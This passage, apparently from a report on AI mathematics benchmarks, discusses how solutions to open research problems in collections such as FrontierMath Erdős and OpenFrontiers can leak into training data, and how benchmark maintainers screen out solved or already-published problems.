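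Once someone solves an open problem, its solution can enter training data. By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's October release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). None of the models Epoch AI had tested had a published knowledge cutoff later than June, which was before any of the solutions. For newer models, Epoch AI suggests removing every problem solved before the model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest. This works for solutions whose dates are public, but it misses proofs that a developer's own model has found and the developer hasn't released. Like the screening in First Proof, it also leaves the harder problems, which lowers later models' scores.

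*OpenFrontiers* (2026), another collection of research problems, also repeats its literature checks. The team removed one problem after a second review found that its answer had already been published. They also moved four problems out of the open set after people or AI systems resolved them in 2026.
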